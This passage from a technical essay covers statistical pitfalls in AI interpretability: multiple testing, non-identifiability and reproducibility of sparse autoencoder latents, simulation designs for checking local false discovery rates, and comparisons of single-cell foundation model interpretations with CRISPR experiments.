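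A second SAE covers the same three dimensions with three other perpendicular latents. Each has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or 0.58, to the original first latent, so none counts as a match. If activations are projections onto these directions, each new latent has a z-value of 9/√3, or 5.2, which corresponds to a local fdr of about 0.03% in the 10,000-latent example. Both SAEs therefore yield almost certain discoveries, but the discovery from the first does not reappear in the second.

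A test of the whole group gives the same result for both SAEs. The sum of the squared z-values is 9² = 81 in the first and 3 × 5.2² = 81 in the second. More generally, a regression on all three latents fits the label equally well in both SAEs, because each set of latents is a linear mixture of the other. A researcher could convert each group's p-value to a z-value and estimate a local fdr for groups, as one could for clusters of near-duplicate latents.

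The result is less precise because the test does not identify which part of a selected group contains the information about the label. The groups must also be small to be useful. The region Gerasimov and colleagues found is so large that almost any concept would be associated with it.

Researchers can also build a more reproducible dictionary before searching it. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used those that reappeared most often to initialise a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, and its one-latent probing accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 65.6% for the ordinary SAE. This approach favours common features, so a researcher looking for a rare concept might discard the latent that represents it.

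The simplest approach is to report each selected latent's reappearance probability next to its local fdr. Retraining the SAE ten times gives an estimate of this probability with a standard error of at most 0.16, which is enough to separate latents that nearly always reappear from those that almost never do.

### When the data fit several explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that multiple testing is a fairly shallow problem because standard corrections exist for it. The paper considers non-identifiability a deeper problem, since several incompatible explanations can fit the evidence equally well. A search then returns one of them for arbitrary reasons, such as the random seed, and a larger search is more likely to find a spurious explanation that fits.

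The paper illustrates this with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher looks for the units that matter by setting the others to zero and checking whether the output stays the same. It does whether the researcher keeps only A, only B, or both. Testing more inputs cannot determine which of these explanations is right. Choosing the smallest one doesn't help either, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

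A different experiment can distinguish between the explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that only B matters predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that only A matters, leaving only the explanation with both units. The paper recommends adding such interventions where possible, and otherwise reporting all the explanations that fit.

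Ghosh and colleagues reach a related conclusion about SAEs. They prove that an SAE trained on part of the data will converge to the same latents as one trained on all of it under four conditions:

- Both runs have the same training objective.
- The samples are large enough to represent the full distribution.
- Training finds the best solution for its data.
- Only one set of latents is best, apart from the order in which they are listed.

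The last condition is identifiability, and extra data cannot supply it.

With a fixed dictionary, whether a latent is associated with a label such as sentiment is usually a well-defined question, and a local fdr can address it. But if another dictionary would divide the same information differently, the claim that this latent is *the* unit with which the network represents sentiment is not well defined. Multiple testing and non-identifiability therefore undermine different claims, and solving one problem does not solve the other.

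Reproducibility doesn't prove correctness either. If researchers reused the same random decoder directions in every run, the latents would match perfectly even though their directions weren't learned. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with firing rates that varied as widely as in real models. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. An SAE could miss the same rare features in every run, and local fdr wouldn't reveal this because it is computed only for candidates in the dictionary.

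### Objections to the statistical view

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers five alternative positions, including the view that better methods will solve these problems without a general theory. It argues in response that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, are themselves statistical remedies, which researchers have introduced case by case.

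Some researchers hold that a network implements one true algorithm, which interpretability should recover. The paper does not dispute this, but points out that they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Others would choose the simplest explanation that fits. Simplicity helps in some cases, but it cannot distinguish A from B in the tiny network, and in larger networks many circuits can be both accurate and minimal.

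In the fourth position, Bordt and colleagues treat explanations as descriptive statistics. The paper accepts this for claims about what a network does on ordinary inputs, but many claims are about what would happen if someone changed a component. The fifth position is to judge explanations by their usefulness. The paper considers this a reasonable goal but argues that a benchmark of usefulness without a null can still reward an analysis that would do equally well on a random network.

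The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses for later tests. Many searches for latents are of this kind.

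## Testing the estimates where the true features are known

Researchers cannot tell from real labels which latents are null, so they cannot check a probe's local fdrs directly. They need data where the null latents are known. They can simulate labels for real activations, build artificial activations from known features, or compare the results with experiments.

### Real activations with simulated labels

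Statisticians call a simulation "plasmode" if it takes its input variables from real data but generates the outcome from a model that the analyst specifies. For a probe, the inputs are the latents' actual activations, so the simulation keeps their zeros, skew and correlations. No published study seems to have tested a sparse probe's local fdrs this way. The following procedure is a proposal:

1. Record every latent's average activation on each document in a large pool.
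2. Choose a small set of latents to be real, and give each a coefficient βⱼ.
3. For each document, calculate the probability 1/(1 + exp(−β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ)), and draw a positive label with that probability.
4. Sample n documents and run the whole probe on them, including any filtering step. Estimate a local fdr for every latent.
5. Record each latent's local fdr, whether the probe selected it, and whether it is null.
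6. Repeat a few hundred times with new real latents, labels and documents.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with different sample sizes, such as 200, 1,000 and 5,000 documents, and different selection rules, such as the top k by mean difference and the lasso. To vary correlation, choose real latents that have many near-duplicates, then ones that have few.

Step 5 depends on the definition of a null feature. Under the fully conditional definition, every latent outside the chosen set is null unless it is an exact copy of a chosen one. Under the marginal definition, any latent correlated with the label counts as real, and in an actual layer that could be nearly all of them. The researcher can create latents that are null under both definitions by taking a block of latents without any real ones and shuffling its rows among the documents. Keeping each row intact preserves the correlations within the block,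 while shuffling the rows breaks the block's links to the label and to the real latents. This version is an easier test because the null latents are no longer correlated with the real ones.

The main weakness is step 3, because the labels follow a model the analyst chose. Real labels might depend on thresholds, on combinations of latents, or on something that no latent represents. Stolte, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation*, tested how a wrong outcome model affects simulations used to compare classifiers. They multiplied the true model's log-odds by 0.5, 2 or 0, and found that these errors made the simulations worse at estimating each classifier's performance and at ranking the classifiers.

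A researcher testing local fdrs could use the same three changes to check their conclusions. Multiplying by zero is especially informative because it makes the labels unrelated to every latent, so every selection is false.

### Scoring the results

To score calibration, the researcher groups latents with similar local fdrs and compares the average local fdr in each group with the share of that group's latents that are null. Xiang and colleagues used forty bins, each 2.5 percentage points wide. Miller and Breheny scored the mfdr in a similar way, but on simulated features and with five wider bins.

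One run is rarely enough to test the estimates. In the 10,000-latent example, about 53 latents have a local fdr between 0.15 and 0.25, and about ten of them are null. Chance alone would move the observed share of nulls up or down by about 5.5 percentage points. With 100 independent runs, this falls to about half a point. Because latents can be correlated, the researcher should calculate the standard error from the differences between runs rather than from the total number of latents.

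A calibrated estimate can still fail to separate real latents from null ones. In the same example, 95% of the latents are null, so giving every latent a local fdr of 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated. Xiang and colleagues prove that any calibrated estimate based on a candidate's test statistic is an average of the true local fdr over candidates with the same estimate. The researcher should therefore also report how many real latents have estimates below a cutoff such as 0.2.

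The researcher compares the sum of the selected latents' local fdrs with the number of those latents that are actually null, in each run as well as on average. When correlation makes the null share of the selected latents differ greatly between studies, a method that always reported the average share would be right on average but wrong in most studies.

Two further comparisons would detect errors that do not show in the overall average. Scoring the estimates separately for rare and common latents would show whether one null distribution fits both. Scoring them on only the selected latents would show whether the selection rule tends to pick null ones, as ranking by unscaled mean difference could, since it favours latents with large variances.

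### Artificial activations with planted features

Simulated labels test the statistics but not the dictionary. Artificial activations can test both, because the researcher also knows which features the dictionary should contain.

*SynthSAEBench* builds its activations from 16,384 features, each a random direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each sample, the program selects which features fire, assigns each a strength, and adds up their directions weighted by strength. About 34 features fire at once. Base rates range from 0.05% to 40%. The program arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a feature can fire only if its parent does and never together with a sibling. The trees imitate relations between concepts, such as "dog" and "bird" both being kinds of "animal".

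The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because the SAEs that researchers train on language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Even the best SAE classified the planted features less accurately than ordinary probes did. Letting more latents fire at once made SAEs miss fewer features but produced more false alarms. Making the features more correlated improved most SAEs' reconstruction but slightly lowered their accuracy as classifiers. Earlier studies showed that SAEs merge correlated features into one latent, which explains this pattern. A merged latent can have a low local fdr for a label that depends on only one of its features.

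Chanin used these activations to create 92 sparse-probing tasks. In each task, the label is whether a planted feature fires, or whether a combination of two or three does. Some tasks serve as negative controls because they use only features that the SAEs have no room to represent, those outside the 4,096 most common. He tested 35 trained SAEs, several damaged ones, and a perfect one whose latents are exactly the 4,096 most common features.

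When the label was a combination of common features, the accuracy of 16-latent probes had a rank correlation of 0.87 with how closely an SAE's directions matched the planted ones. For the negative controls, the correlations were between −0.22 and 0.19. But when the label was a single common feature, a probe could be nearly perfect even if its latents matched the true features poorly. Almost every trained SAE gave an accuracy above 0.99, although the SAEs' average cosine similarity to the planted features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

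Neither study estimates how many selected latents are null, but their materials would allow it. With the perfect SAE, the latents are the features, so any miscalibration must come from the probe or the local fdr estimate. Repeating the test with a trained SAE would add the dictionary's errors. The negative controls would be especially useful here, because a trained latent's direction overlaps slightly with those of many features it does not represent, so it may respond weakly to the target. With enough samples, even a weak response would produce a large z-value and a local fdr close to zero. That estimate would be correct under the marginal definition, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the latent represents the target feature.

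*SynthSAEBench* assumes that every feature is a linear direction, and nobody knows how strongly the features of a real network are correlated. At the standard settings, the random correlations between the variables that determine firing are typically only about 0.05, far lower than those between near-duplicate latents. The paper describes the benchmark as a lower bound because an SAE that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed on a language model. The same applies to a local fdr estimator, so passing the test would be weak evidence that the estimator works on real activations.

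Results can also depend heavily on the details of the artificial data. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 planted features fire equally often instead of at varying rates, the share that a TopK SAE recovered rose from 43% to 99.9%, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered only three features.

### Training a network to estimate the false discovery proportion

Since simulated data come with the right answers, they can also serve as training data. Vilella, Machkour and colleagues (2026), in *Learning False Discovery Rate Control via Model-Based Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to estimate the false discovery proportion of a selected list. The network replaces one step of an existing method, the T-Rex Selector, which works as follows:

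1. Add random dummy variables, which have no relation to the outcome, to the real candidates.
2. Let a stepwise method select variables one at a time, and stop once a set number of dummies have entered.
3. Repeat with new dummies, 20 times in their experiments.
4. Keep the candidates that enter in more than a chosen share of the repetitions.

The original method uses a formula to estimate the false discovery proportion for each choice of settings, then picks the settings that select the most candidates while keeping the estimate within the target. The formula is designed to overestimate the proportion, which guarantees control of the FDR but causes the method to miss real features.

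Vilella and colleagues' network instead predicts the false discovery proportion from the candidates' selection frequencies and the settings. They trained it on 1.4 million artificial data sets, with features from 14 families of distributions, and penalised underestimates 10% more than overestimates. They tested it on a type of distribution not in the training data. It found more real features than the formula at every noise level, but sometimes underestimated the proportion when the signal was weak.

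A harder test used 100 simulated genetic studies with realistic correlations. Each study had 300 people and an average of 523 genetic variants, ten of which caused the disease. The target FDR was 20%.

| | Original formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | 15.2% | 20.8% |
| Standard deviation of the false discovery proportion | 22.2 points | 27.3 points |
| Share of disease-causing variants found | 14.9% | 17.3% |

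The excess over 20% could be chance, since an average over 100 studies has a standard error of 2.7 points. The gain is also small, from about 1.5 variants per study to 1.7. The large standard deviations matter more to someone with a single data set, because with so few real variants on a list, one false selection can make up a third of it or more.

The network's accuracy is not guaranteed and depends on how closely the real data resemble its training data. In the main experiment, each data set had 150 candidates, three of them real, and a linear outcome. A sentiment probe could have hundreds of real latents. SAE latents also combine exact zeros with continuous positive values, which none of the 14 families does. If the estimate were wrong for such data, a user could not tell from the network's output.

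Training on real activations with simulated labels would remove the mismatch in the features but not in the labels, so the researcher should then test the network on labels from a different kind of model. The current network also gives one number for the whole list, so it does not replace a local fdr for each latent.

### What replication can confirm

With real labels, a researcher can still check the estimates by testing the same latents on new texts. The share that fail to replicate is a poor estimate of the share that are null, because non-null latents sometimes fail too. In the 10,000-latent example, 17% of latents at z = 3 are null. On an equally large new sample, about 30% of these latents at z = 3 would have a z-value below 2.

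Sign changes are more informative. A null latent's new z-value has the opposite sign half the time, while a real latent in this example almost never changes sign. About 9% of the latents at z = 3 would change sign, and doubling that gives an estimated local fdr of 18%, close to the true 17%. Weak real latents also change sign occasionally, so the estimate tends to be slightly too high. The researcher could apply this check to each bin of local fdrs without knowing which latents are null.

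The check only tests for an association within one source of texts, so a quirk of that source, such as the final full stops in AI writing, would replicate almost perfectly. A latent that later layers do not use would replicate just as well, because its activation still predicts the label. The researcher has to intervene on a latent to learn whether the network uses it.

### Interventions and laboratory experiments

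Biology allows a further test because researchers can intervene on the cells a network describes as well as on the network itself. The networks Geneformer and scGPT were each trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells. Researchers have used their attention weights, which control how much the representation of one gene draws on that of another, to infer which genes regulate which. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared scores based on these weights with experiments that used CRISPR to suppress one gene at a time and measured which other genes changed in activity.

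The table shows how well different scores identified the genes that changed. Simple properties of a gene, such as how much its activity varies between cells, can be computed without a network and do not depend on which gene the experimenters suppressed.

| Score | AUC, K562 cells | AUC, RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
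| Variance of the gene's activity | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three simple properties combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to the three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Attention predicted the experimental results better than chance in both types of cell, so the association replicated. But it added almost no predictive power beyond the three simple properties. It seems to have worked mainly by identifying genes that tend to change no matter what the experimenters suppress.

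Kendiukhov also switched off the 50 attention heads in Geneformer whose scores best matched known regulatory relationships. The AUC did not fall significantly, going from 0.704 to 0.701, while switching off 20 random heads reduced it to 0.697. The 50 heads were therefore not especially important for this prediction. He acknowledges that the study lacks a decisive positive control, a known causal relationship that the tests should detect, so the negative results could partly reflect the tests' limitations.

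A companion study, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), applies similar tests to SAE latents. About 52% of Geneformer's latents matched at least one known biological category after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Kendiukhov then switched off 50 well-annotated latents one at a time. The typical latent affected the network's output 2.4 times as much for genes in its category as for other genes, which is evidence that the network uses these latents as their annotations suggest.

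The laboratory comparison was less favourable. Suppressing a gene changed at least one latent in 92 of 100 cases, but only three of 48 genes known to regulate others produced changes in latents that matched their known targets. A third study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), traced how switching off one latent affects later ones. Its predictions agreed with the direction of change in CRISPR experiments 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A latent can therefore be part of the network's computation without corresponding to a causal relationship in the cell.

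Incomplete reference lists make such comparisons harder to interpret, as with the HIV mutations. Suppose a group of features has a correctly estimated local fdr of 0.1. If the reference list contains only 70% of real features, about 63% of the group will be on it, and the other 37% will look false. Direct intervention avoids this problem, but the researcher must select latents at random from each range of local fdrs. The 50 latents in the companion study all had rich annotations, so the results do not show how often a typical latent would pass.
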